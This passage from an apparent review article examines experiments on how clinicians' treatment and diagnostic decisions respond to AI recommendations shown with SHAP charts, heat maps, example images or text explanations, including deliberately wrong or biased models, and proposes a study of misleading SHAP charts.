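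Most of these experiments use written patient cases, called vignettes. Only two experiments show SHAP charts. The others use different feature-based explanations, which list the inputs that counted most, or no explanation.

### A wrong antidepressant and a list of reasons

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked 220 US clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. Each clinician saw 17 cases, five without advice and 12 with a recommendation labelled as coming from a machine learning model. The researchers had made up the recommendations, and one in three was wrong. For a patient with heart disease linked to high blood pressure, for instance, the wrong recommendation was venlafaxine, a poorer choice for such a patient under guidelines.

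Some recommendations had no explanation. Others had a placebo explanation, which stated only that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnosis codes. A third group had a feature-based explanation, which named four items from the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the prediction. The rest came with prescribing rules of thumb from two specialists, such as preferring a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia.

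Five other specialists rated 24 antidepressants for each patient as 0 (worst choice), 0.5 (fair) or 1 (best). A clinician's accuracy was the average rating of the drugs chosen, so it is not a percentage of correct answers. Without any advice, the average was 0.357. With advice, it was:

| Explanation | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
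| Feature-based | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Rules of thumb | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Wrong advice lowered accuracy to 0.299 on average, significantly below the unaided score. Of the four kinds of explanation, only the feature-based one gave a score with wrong advice (0.262) that differed significantly from the unaided score. However, Jacobs and colleagues report no significant difference between that score and the 0.298 for wrong advice with no explanation, so the results do not show that the list of features made wrong advice more harmful.

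Their confidence intervals imply a margin of error of about ±0.07 on that gap of 0.036, so the list of features could have helped slightly or done more damage than the wrong advice did by itself. Reliably detecting a true gap of 0.036 would take well over a thousand decisions in each condition, and this experiment had at most 220. The study still shows that a list of features did not protect clinicians from wrong advice.

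Overall, clinicians scored 0.356 with advice and 0.357 without it, although a clinician who always took the top recommendation would have scored 0.667. The researchers chose the error rate, and with fewer wrong recommendations the average with advice would have been closer to the 0.384 that clinicians scored when the advice was right. Even that was not significantly better than the unaided score.

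There was no model for the feature lists to describe, so they could not be faithful or unfaithful. The experiment therefore tests how clinicians respond to plausible reasons for bad advice, not the errors that correlated inputs cause in SHAP values. Clinicians could also avoid the bad advice easily, because the screen listed five drugs and only the first was a poor choice when the recommendation was wrong.

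### How far advice moves a dose

A panel can call an antidepressant right or wrong, but doses are a matter of degree. Researchers therefore often measure the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from a first answer towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a doctor plans to give 100 ml of fluid an hour, sees a recommendation of 300 ml and settles on 200 ml. The weight of advice is the change the doctor made divided by the change recommended, which is 100/200 = 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means full adoption. The measure doesn't reflect whether 300 ml was a good dose. It also doesn't show the size of the change, since the weight would still be 0.5 if the recommendation had been 900 ml and the doctor had settled on 500 ml.

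Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, measured influence more simply, by comparing the doses that different doctors prescribed for the same patient. The 86 intensive care doctors chose doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. Depending on the case, they saw the patient's data alone or with one addition: what other doctors had given similar patients, an AI's recommended doses, or those doses with an explanation. The recommendations came from the AI Clinician, a program trained on the records of 17,083 patients. It sorts patients into 750 groups with similar measurements and recommends doses for each group.

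Doctors who saw the AI's advice prescribed fluid doses that differed on average by 90 ml an hour from those of doctors who saw only the patient's data. When doctors also saw the explanation, the average difference was 85 ml an hour. For the vasopressor, the difference was 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute with or without the explanation. The advice influenced prescriptions, but adding the explanation did not measurably change the size of that influence.

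The 90 ml probably overstates the influence of the advice. The researchers measured the size of each difference and ignored its direction, so even two groups of doctors with the same information would have differed somewhat. Doctors who saw their colleagues' doses differed from the baseline by 70 ml an hour, which was not statistically significant. There was also no agreed right dose for these patients, so the study can't show whether the advice made treatment better or worse.

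The explanation was weak. It listed the five inputs on which the patient was most typical of the assigned group, which is a reason to put the patient in that group but not to give a particular dose. Some doctors commented that the inputs did not seem physiologically plausible. A more convincing explanation might have had a larger effect, whether helpful or harmful.

### Unsafe advice at a simulated bedside

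In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward instead of giving them written vignettes. The ward had a mannequin, working monitors, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor examined six patients with sepsis and prescribed fluid and a vasopressor. A screen then showed a recommendation, and the doctor could change the doses. Finally, the doctor said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out automatically.

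The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves. Two of the six were unsafe because the doses were extreme. For example, one would have sharply increased the vasopressor in a patient with infected, leaking heart valves whose blood pressure was already raised.

Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The 92% figure for unsafe advice in the paper's abstract also includes cases where doctors let the recommendation through and asked for a senior opinion. A senior colleague would probably have stopped most of those recommendations. Without those senior opinions, about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations would have gone ahead.

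This is more reassuring than the antidepressant experiment, but the task was easier. Extreme doses are easy to notice, and Festor and colleagues say their strict definition of "unsafe" may have led them to overestimate how often doctors would intervene. The doctors also had no time pressure and knew that nobody had tested the system on new patients. A slightly unsuitable antidepressant is harder to notice, and is probably closer to the errors a clinician would see from a program that usually works well.

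A doctor could also reject an extreme dose as unsafe and still prescribe more than before seeing the advice. The weight of advice did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations. Vasopressor doses moved by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice and by only 0.01 after safe advice, while fluid doses moved by 40 ml an hour after unsafe advice and 80 after safe advice. Under the formula, the same weight produces a larger change when the advice is further from the first dose. With a weight of 0.2, advice that is 0.05 above the first dose moves it by 0.01, but advice that is 0.40 above moves it by 0.08.

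Asking for a second opinion provided some protection against unsafe advice. Doctors wanted one in 40% of cases before they saw any advice and in 57% after they saw unsafe advice. The doctors most influenced by the unsafe advice tended to be the ones who asked. In one unsafe case per doctor, the nurse argued for letting the recommendation go ahead, and two doctors, both junior, gave in.

Every recommendation came with four kinds of explanation, including a list of the five most important inputs. In principle, a doctor who doubts a recommendation can use the explanation to find the flaw. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) tested whether doctors did this, using gaze recordings from 19 of the same 38 doctors. Their eyes rested on the AI screen an average of 962 times in unsafe cases and 704 times in safe ones. Their eyes rested on the explanations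 an average of 94 times in unsafe cases and 75 times in safe ones, which was not a significant difference.

The paper interprets this as a lack of evidence that explanations keep doctors from following bad advice. That is fair, but the result is not good evidence that explanations fail to do so. Looks at the explanations rose by about a quarter, compared with just over a third for the whole screen, and 19 doctors were too few to establish whether the smaller rise was real. The explanations were also identical for the safe and unsafe advice about a given patient, so they gave no extra clue when the advice was unsafe. Every recommendation came with an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether doctors would have stopped more or fewer unsafe doses without one.

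### Higher ratings for a SHAP chart, but similar decisions

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) tested SHAP explanations in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*. They retrained the AI Clinician on newer data and asked 24 intensive care clinicians from one US hospital system to treat four patients while thinking aloud. They chose moments when the AI's recommendation differed from what most clinicians had done for similar patients. Each clinician treated the first patient without AI and the second with a recommendation in words. For the third patient, the recommendation came with a SHAP chart, and for the fourth, it came with a chart comparing five possible treatments.

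Clinicians rated the AI as more useful with the SHAP chart than with words alone, by 0.83 points on a seven-point scale. They also rated it 1.08 points higher for improving their confidence. But they chose the AI's treatment about 42% of the time whether or not they saw a chart. Without any AI, 33% chose the same treatment.

Each percentage comes from 24 decisions (42% is 10 decisions and 33% is 8), so the study could easily have missed an effect of the chart on agreement. Clinicians also always saw the four formats in the same order, so they may have rated the AI more highly with the SHAP chart partly because they had got used to the AI.

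The recordings also show that counting agreement misses much of how clinicians used the advice. Seven of the 24 clinicians gave no sign that the AI influenced any of their decisions, and two accepted at least part of every recommendation. Three either followed a recommendation completely or ignored it, depending on how sure they were. The other twelve used only parts of the advice, for example accepting the fluid but not the vasopressor, or trying fluid first and keeping the vasopressor for later.

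Like the explanation in the 2023 dosing study, the SHAP chart showed why the patient belonged to a group. Sivaraman and colleagues trained a separate model for each of the 750 groups to predict whether a patient was in it, and applied SHAP to that model. A long bar for blood urea nitrogen, a kidney test, meant the test result helped place the patient in the group, but it gave no reason to choose fluid over a vasopressor.

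At least one clinician read a SHAP bar as a reason for treatment and went against the recommendation partly because they could not see "why a low [blood urea nitrogen] would lead to starting fluids and not vasopressors". This is only one decision, and nobody can say whether rejecting the advice was a mistake. Another clinician had assumed that the advice depended on the pressure in a large vein near the heart and spent extra effort guessing where it came from.

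Sivaraman and colleagues also mention that they preferred this combination of model and SHAP partly because its explanations looked more clinically sensible than those of the alternatives they tried. Developers have an obvious motive to do the same, but a chart picked for its plausibility can make the model look more sensible than it is.

### What clinicians report and what they do

Surveys often ask clinicians whether an explanation was useful, but such ratings did not predict doctors' behaviour in two experiments. In the dosing study by Nagendran and colleagues, doctors who rated the explanations as more useful did not prescribe doses closer to the explained advice. In the simulated ward, doctors' ratings of each type of explanation were unrelated to how often they looked at it.

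In the antidepressant study, clinicians who described themselves as extremely familiar with machine learning found the recommendations more helpful than others did, but chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those with no familiarity. Clinicians made worse choices after wrong advice than without any advice, but were about as confident in them (3.62 out of 5, compared with 3.67).

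A low correlation between usefulness ratings and compliance could mean that clinicians are poor judges of what influenced them, or that they use "useful" to mean something other than persuasive. For example, a doctor may find an explanation very useful because it shows that the AI has overlooked a heart condition, and therefore reject the AI's advice. In either case, usefulness ratings for SHAP charts are poor evidence of whether the charts change treatment.

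*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes from earlier clinical studies that almost all types of explanation influence how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell correct advice from incorrect advice. The treatment experiments only partly support this. None shows that a feature-based explanation made clinicians better at rejecting bad advice. But in the two sepsis studies that compared advice with and without such an explanation, the explanation had no detectable effect on how closely clinicians followed the advice.

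### Blood orders: SHAP with and without an interpretation

An experiment on ordering blood before surgery did find such an influence. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (npj Digital Medicine, 2025) tested 63 surgeons and physicians with experience of these orders. They made each decision before seeing the advice and again afterwards. The advice was a result alone, a result with a SHAP chart, or a result with a SHAP chart and a clinical interpretation of it. Each format had six vignettes, and the order of the formats varied between participants.

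The average weight of advice was about 0.5 for the result alone, 0.6 with SHAP and just over 0.7 with both SHAP and the interpretation. It rose most among senior doctors, from 0.34 to 0.57 with SHAP and 0.73 when the interpretation was added. In surgical departments, the differences were small and not significant (0.48, 0.50 and 0.58). Usability scores rose from 60 out of 100 to 69 and then 73, and trust and satisfaction also rose. Unlike in the dosing study, people who gave higher ratings also tended to follow the advice more.

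Whether a higher weight of advice is good depends on the advice. Suppose a surgeon plans to order 2 units of blood and the program recommends 6. With weights of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the final order is 4, 4.4 and 4.8 units, regardless of how much the patient needs. If the patient needs 6 units, an explanation that raises the weight brings the order closer to the right amount. If the patient needs 2, it wastes more of a scarce product and exposes the patient to more unnecessary blood.

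The main outcomes of the blood product study were acceptance, trust, satisfaction and usability. These measure how well clinicians received the advice, and they can't show whether SHAP improved their judgement. To show that, an analysis would have to separate cases by whether the advice was right and find that SHAP increased the weight clinicians gave the advice only or mainly when it was.

The written interpretation had the larger total effect, and there is some reason to worry about it. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a large simulation of clinical decision support with clinical experts, explanations in words led to severe overreliance, although they could help when combined with highlighted images. A fluent paragraph may persuade clinicians whether or not the advice is sound. But a SHAP interpretation that warned about correlated inputs might have the opposite effect.

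*Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* found that adding an explanation to a model's output did not significantly change clinicians' satisfaction, trust or understanding. The blood product study found otherwise, possibly because the task, the wording or the quality of the advice differed.

### Wrong labels and contrary evidence

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether clinicians eventually notice bad advice when patients do worse than predicted. Its two experiments had 105 and 118 physicians, who were recruited online and reported their own profession. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learnt whether the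 patient had recovered. The physicians received no explanations and no other information about the patients.

The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. Physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Afterwards, they rated its effectiveness for each group on a scale from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups (70 minus 20), but the average ratings were 70 for the patients labelled highly sensitive and 51 for the others.

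Giving the drug to fewer of the patients labelled less sensitive helped make the labels look correct to a physician who checked only total recoveries. With these treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive would recover, compared with 14 of the 30 labelled less sensitive. To discover the error, the physician had to compare treated patients in the two groups. If everyone had received the drug, 21 patients in each group would have recovered, so believing the labels meant about seven fewer recoveries in the group labelled less sensitive.

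In the second experiment, the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians still gave it to 78% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 68 for the highly sensitive group and 47 for the others, when the correct rating was 0. In the highly sensitive group, a typical physician would have seen about 16 of 23 treated patients and 5 of 7 untreated patients recover. Those rates are almost equal, but it is easy for a physician to overlook so few untreated patients.

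The question may have caused some of the overestimate, because some physicians may have answered with the percentage of treated patients who recovered instead of the difference the drug made. That percentage was 70, and the average rating for the highly sensitive group was close to 70 in both experiments. Such answers would not explain why ratings differed between the two labels, so the evidence that the labels influenced physicians is stronger than the evidence that physicians misjudged the drug.

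It was also sensible for the physicians to follow the labels at first, because they knew nothing about the disease and nobody had told them that the classification was experimental. In a real hospital, they would have had each patient's history and their own knowledge to check the labels against. An earlier study by the same group found similar behaviour in members of the public who saw labels that were not described as coming from AI, so the experiments do not show that the problem is specific to AI. In the first experiment, physicians' opinions of the AI's reliability had no significant effect on how often they gave the drug.

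Real treatment decisions can involve a similar conflict between AI and other evidence. *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (2024) gave physicians two competing sources of evidence for cancer treatment decisions. It reports quantitative evidence that some relied too much on the AI and qualitative signs that others were too reluctant to use it.

The experiments by Vinas and colleagues suggest that experience alone may not correct the beliefs doctors form from a misleading SHAP chart. If a chart leads doctors to withhold a treatment from certain patients, the doctors can't see that it would have worked. This is the asthma problem in reverse, because a lack of treatment can make a responsive group look unresponsive.

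### The experiment that is missing

No known experiment has shown clinicians a SHAP chart distorted by collinearity, a learnt bias or unsuitable data and then measured how they treat the patient. The experiment in *JAMA* used deliberately biased models but concerned diagnosis. Jacobs and colleagues measured treatment decisions when clinicians were given advice the researchers knew was wrong, but did not use SHAP. Sivaraman and colleagues used SHAP but did not vary whether the chart was misleading, and their patients had no agreed right treatment.

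To test collinearity, researchers could use the fact that two equally accurate models can give a patient the same score for different reasons. In sepsis, for example, low blood pressure and high lactate often occur together. Suppose one model relies mostly on blood pressure and another mostly on lactate, and both predict a 40% risk of death for the same patient. Researchers could randomly assign clinicians to see:

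- the patient's record only
- the record and the 40% score
- the record, the score and the chart that gives most of the credit to blood pressure
- the record, the score and the chart that gives most of the credit to lactate

The clinicians would then choose doses of fluid and a vasopressor. If those who saw the blood pressure chart gave more vasopressor than those who saw the lactate chart, the chart must have caused the difference, because the patient and the score were the same. Both charts could be faithful to their models, but the difference between them would not be a good reason for a doctor to treat the patient differently. An expert panel that had not seen the AI's output would decide beforehand which doses were acceptable, so the researchers could tell harmless changes in dose from harmful ones.

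A test of model bias would need a different comparison, because the bias affects the score as well as the chart. Clinicians could decide whether to admit pneumonia patients using a model that had learnt that asthma lowers the risk of death. One group would see only the score and another would also see the SHAP chart. Because clinicians might well notice this bias on the chart, researchers should also test a less obvious one, such as the cost-based program's use of past spending.

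Unsuitable data can change a SHAP chart without changing the model's score. Researchers could compute the same patient's SHAP values against two background groups that give age opposite signs. They could also replace a missing lactate result with the median and see whether clinicians who are shown a short lactate bar are less likely to order the test. A third group of clinicians would see the same bar marked "not measured".

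Each kind of chart should appear with both right and wrong scores. *Fool Me Once?* found that whether the explanation and the advice were both right or both wrong strongly predicted how useful the explanation was. The experiment should therefore include sensible-looking charts next to wrong scores. The program should give a risk, as most programs with SHAP charts do, rather than recommend a dose. *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* also used predicted outcomes instead of treatment recommendations, because earlier work had found that prescriptive advice biases decisions more.

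After the last case, the researchers could ask each clinician whether they thought a long bar described the model, the population or the treatment. Better training or labelling might solve much of the problem if the charts changed treatment decisions mainly among clinicians who thought the bar described the treatment, but probably not if the charts had just as much effect on clinicians who understood the bars correctly.

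The experiment would have to be large to detect a gap as small as the one in the antidepressant study. With 250 clinicians, each would have to make at least four decisions in every condition, and probably more, because decisions by the same person tend to be similar.

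## Experiments on diagnosis and triage with wrong or biased AI

In most of the treatment experiments, researchers could more easily measure how much advice changed a decision than whether the change was a mistake. Diagnosis is easier to score because a patient either has pneumonia or does not. Researchers can measure overreliance by counting how often clinicians agree with a model that wrongly predicts pneumonia.

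An explanation that makes clinicians follow all advice more readily can still raise their average accuracy if the AI is usually right, so the results for right and wrong advice need to be separated.

None of these experiments used real SHAP values. Two showed clinicians SHAP-like charts of contributing factors, with values the researchers had made up. The others used heat maps (attributions drawn over an image), example images or text.

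### A model that predicted pneumonia from old age

The most direct test of whether clinicians notice a biased model is a randomised trial by Sarah Jabbour's team at the University of Michigan, published in *JAMA* in December 2023. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read vignettes describing the symptoms, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray of patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, they judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) were causes.

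Each clinician reviewed nine vignettes. The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, reports that the first two had no AI input, the next six included an AI's ratings for the three diseases, and the last included advice from a hypothetical colleague. Three of the six AI vignettes used ratings from a standard model, and the other three used ratings from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see either the ratings alone (231 people) or the ratings with a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that influenced them most (226 people).

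The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which the team trained to predict age but presented as a predictor of pneumonia. It therefore rated patients aged 80 or over as highly likely to have pneumonia. Its heat map highlighted bones, which lose density with age, instead of the lungs.

| Share of diagnoses that were right | Ratings only | Ratings and heat map |
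|---|---|---|
| No AI (all clinicians) | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Clinicians who saw the biased model's heat maps were still 9.1 percentage points less accurate than clinicians without AI (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 13.2). The estimated benefit of the heat maps was 2.3 points (interval −2.7 to 7.2). The trial therefore does not rule out a modest benefit, but even the upper limit of 7.2 points is well below the 11.3 points that clinicians lost when they saw the biased ratings alone.

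Most of the loss was in specificity, meaning clinicians more often diagnosed diseases the patients did not have. According to the University of Michigan, the clinicians also recommended treatments based on their diagnoses. An 85-year-old with heart failure who was wrongly diagnosed with pneumonia could get unnecessary antibiotics.

The same figures give a rough estimate of how much bias would cancel the benefit of an AI. Suppose it behaves like the biased model for a share p of patients and like the standard model for the rest. Without heat maps, the average change in accuracy is 2.9 × (1 − p) − 11.3 × p, which reaches zero when p is about 20%. With heat maps, it reaches zero at about 33%. In a hospital below those shares, average accuracy would improve even if the oldest patients were getting worse diagnoses than before.

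### Why the heat maps did not help

The researchers had expected clinicians to notice the problem. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the explanations were meant to be obvious because the model focused entirely on areas unrelated to the disease. *Combining chest X-rays and electronic health record (EHR) data using machine learning* (2021) also suggests that clinicians might recognise such a shortcut and discount the result, in its case a model that focused on pacemakers when predicting heart failure.

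To do that, a clinician has to notice that the highlighted area is irrelevant, realise that this is a fault in the model, and give the model's rating less weight. The first step may be hard because a heat map shows only a location, so a reader who sees a highlighted collarbone can't tell from it that the model is using bone density as a sign of age. The second step requires some knowledge of how models fail. According to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, 66.7% of the participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics, and only 31.6% had used decision support tools before. The third step is difficult when the rating is believable, as a rating that points to pneumonia usually is for a patient over 80. The accuracy figures do not show which step failed.

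A SHAP chart would make it easier to identify the input behind the prediction, because a bar labelled "age 84" names it, while a heat map leaves the clinician to infer age from a highlighted collarbone. But age is also a sensible reason to suspect pneumonia, so the bar would look less odd than a heat map over the bones. The clinician would have to notice that the chart showed no contribution from fever, oxygen level or the state of the lungs, because the model used only age. Real biased models usually mix a bad reason with several good ones, so their charts would look more normal. The trial is strong evidence that heat maps are a poor safeguard against bias, but only indirect evidence about SHAP.

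Heat maps may add little even when the AI is good. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias in their methods.

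### Skin diagnoses by lay people and physicians

An August 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* seems to contradict the Michigan trial, at least for physicians. Its preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), reports two experiments. In the first, 623 people with no medical background decided whether each of 12 skin photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two.

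Everyone saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Some people also saw a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. Their accuracy changed as follows, in percentage points:

| Shown with the AI's answer | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
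| Text | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The order is the same in both columns, as one would expect if the explanations differed mainly in how persuasive they were. Text did the most damage when the AI was wrong, but it still had the best overall result, a gain of 7.7 points against 4.8 for confidence only, because the AI was right 83% of the time. On these figures, text would do better than confidence alone whenever the AI was right in more than about 58% of cases. Choosing an explanation by average accuracy alone would therefore favor text without revealing the damage it did when the AI was wrong.

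The misleading texts seldom contained invented findings. In one case the AI called a harmless but unusual mole a melanoma, and the text described its asymmetry, which is a real warning sign for melanoma. Features like this were often only partly present or hard to see. A SHAP chart can mislead in a similar way, because every value on it may be correct and medically relevant even when the prediction is wrong.

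The second experiment gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming up to three possible diagnoses from a photograph, without a list of options. Without AI, their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time, and the AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy did not change significantly with any kind of explanation. Text explanations helped least, with a gain of 17.7 points compared with about 26 for the AI's answer and confidence alone, although that difference could be due to chance. However, physicians who saw text explanations were better at being confident when they were right and doubtful when they were wrong.

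Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resisted the AI's errors. Zewe quotes the lead author's explanation in the MIT news article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*: clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, while lay people use the AI's explanation to form an opinion.

That may be true, but the accuracy figures are weak evidence for it, because physicians who are right 11.5% of the time have little accuracy to lose. Each of them saw two or three cases in which the AI was wrong. If they did about as well on those cases as on the rest, the average physician had only 0.3 correct answers that the AI could have changed to wrong ones. A physician who replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would have followed bad advice with no change in accuracy. To find out how often this happened, the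 researchers would have to count how many of the physicians' wrong answers matched the AI's.

Xu and colleagues also compared the physicians with 320 medical students on the same task. They called participants "deferential" if they were right only when the AI was right and wrong every time it was wrong. The share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points higher among students. Xu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that expertise protects people. But here too, a weak diagnostician who ignored the AI's wrong advice would probably have got those cases wrong anyway and could have counted as deferential.

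### Why physicians lost accuracy in one study and not the other

| | Michigan trial | Skin study (physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Judge three common diseases from a full case | Name a skin disease from a photograph |
| Accuracy without AI | 73.0% | 11.5% |
| AI errors | Deliberate bias, in half of the AI vignettes | The model's own mistakes, in about a fifth of cases |
| Explanation | None or heat map | None, heat map, similar images or text |
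| Change with biased or wrong AI | −11.3 points, or −9.1 with heat map | No significant change |

The type of explanation cannot be the main reason for the difference, because clinicians in the Michigan trial lost the most accuracy when they had no explanation at all. Expertise does not explain it well either. Hospital clinicians see respiratory failure regularly and were good at diagnosing its causes, whereas the primary care physicians struggled. If skill at the task protected people, the hospital clinicians should have been misled less.

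The kind of error may have affected how readily doctors doubted the AI. A high rating for pneumonia in a very old patient fits what doctors expect. But the skin model tended to fail on photographs with atypical symptoms or unexpected features, which might make a doctor more suspicious of its answer.

The most likely reason is that clinicians' accuracy had less room to fall in the skin study. In the Michigan trial, a clinician who accepted a false rating for pneumonia often turned a correct "no" into a wrong "yes". In the skin study, bad advice mostly replaced one wrong answer with another, so the study is only weak evidence against the finding that clinicians follow a biased model. Its result for lay people is much firmer, because they were right 69.7% of the time without AI and their losses were large.

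### Charts of contributing factors

The two experiments closest to SHAP produced less dramatic results. In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023) studied triage, the decision about who gets scarce treatment. They asked 32 anaesthesia and intensive care physicians in Vienna to read the records of 59 critically ill patients and estimate each one's chance of survival. The physicians then saw a computer's estimate, gave a second estimate, and chose between intensive care and palliative care.

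The physicians saw the same predetermined estimates from what they believed were two AI systems. Only one system came with an explanation, a chart that ranked the most influential factors. Some of the factors were fictional, and all the values were random.

The median weight of advice was 0.31 with the chart, which gave meaningless reasons for the estimate, and 0.35 without it, a difference that was not significant. Some physicians questioned items on the chart. When the researchers asked about trust in February 2023, at least seven months after the last session, those who remembered rated the system with the chart a median of 7 out of 10 and the system without it 4. The chart seems to have increased trust in the system without changing how closely physicians followed its advice.

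The advice moved survival estimates by a median of only 4 percentage points, but such a change can matter near the threshold for admission. The researchers calculated that a patient with an estimated survival of about 51% had a 50% chance of a place in intensive care, and a patient with an estimate 4 points higher had a chance of about 64%.

Like the blood product study, this experiment did not separate right advice from wrong, so it could not measure overreliance. The strep throat experiment could not do so either, for a different reason. Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, tested 121 clinicians who treat patients remotely. Each diagnosed four patients with the help of the Centor score, a standard checklist, and then four more with an AI. Clinicians saw the AI's answer with one of three additions:

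- a bar chart of how much redness, pus, enlarged tonsils and a "strawberry" tongue had counted for or against strep throat
- example photographs of throats with the same diagnosis and with the opposite one
- figures for the AI's general performance, such as its sensitivity

The researchers set the bars by hand to imitate the output of a method like Shapley values. Clinicians were more accurate with the AI than with the Centor score, but they trusted it less and asked for an in-person test more often. The three additions involved trade-offs between trust and understanding.

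Despite the paper's title, the gain in accuracy is weak evidence about explanations, because the AI was right about every patient and no group saw its answer alone. The Centor score was also a weak comparison, since it put the probability of strep throat at no more than 17% even for patients who had it. A clinician who took those probabilities literally would have called every patient negative and been right half the time. The experiment also couldn't show whether the bars would have helped clinicians catch an AI mistake, because the AI made none.

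### Examples and written reasoning

Example images can make a wrong diagnosis more convincing, even though they seem easy to understand. Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, asked six radiologists to judge 36 lung nodules with a model that was wrong about half of them. Some predictions came with scores for the nodule's visible features, such as roundness, and some also came with example images of those features. With both scores and images, the radiologists did better when the model was right and worse when it was wrong. The scores alone made little difference when it was wrong. Each of these comparisons had 36 judgements, so the pattern could easily be chance, although it matches the results for lay people in the skin study.

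Average results can also hide large differences between clinicians. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked nine sonographers and one obstetric doctor to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Their mean error was 23.5 days when they worked alone, 15.7 days with a model's estimate, and 14.3 days when they also saw heat maps and parts of similar images from the training data. The last improvement was not significant. One participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% when the explanations were added, while another's fell from 97% to 69%.

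In this study the larger problem was too little reliance on the model. The model's mean error was 9.4 days, so most participants would have done better to copy it. Nicolson and colleagues counted a case as over-reliance if a participant relied on the model when its estimate was worse than the participant's own, and as under-reliance if the participant did not rely on it when its estimate was better. With explanations, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance. Participants who found the explanations helpful tended to improve, unlike the doctors in the sepsis dosing experiment, but with only ten participants this is weak evidence.

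*Fool Me Once?* has the best evidence that an explanation can expose an error. In the study, 85 doctors and medical students each read 80 chest X-rays with an AI that was right 70% of the time, and three radiologists rated how factually correct each explanation was. When the AI was wrong, participants were more likely to spot the mistake if they saw a poor explanation than if they saw the diagnosis alone, but they were more likely to agree with the wrong diagnosis if the explanation was largely correct.

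This helps explain why a bad explanation could be useful there but not in the Michigan trial. If a text describes a shadow at the base of the left lung and there is no shadow, a doctor can see that the text is false. A heat map over the collarbones contains no claim that a doctor can check against the patient. SHAP charts have a similar weakness, because the lactate and blood pressure they show are normally the patient's real values. When the score is wrong, the chart is more like the largely correct explanations that misled people.

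A newer study reports that written reasoning helps radiologists catch errors. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 patients each. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Compared with the group without AI, accuracy was 5.0 percentage points higher with the plain diagnosis, 2.5 points higher with the list and 12.2 points higher with the reasoning. Only the last difference was statistically significant.

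| Share of radiologists' answers that matched the AI's | Plain diagnosis | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's diagnosis and explanation both right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| AI's diagnosis and explanation both wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

The claim about catching errors holds only in comparison with the list, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses just as often with step-by-step reasoning as with the plain diagnosis. Some of the advantage probably came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right about 16 of the 20 patients when it reasoned step by step and about 15 when it gave a plain diagnosis. That one extra patient could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 percentage points between those groups. Spitzer and colleagues still found an advantage after adjusting statistically for whether the advice was right, but not when they looked only at patients for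 whom all three formats were right or all three were wrong.

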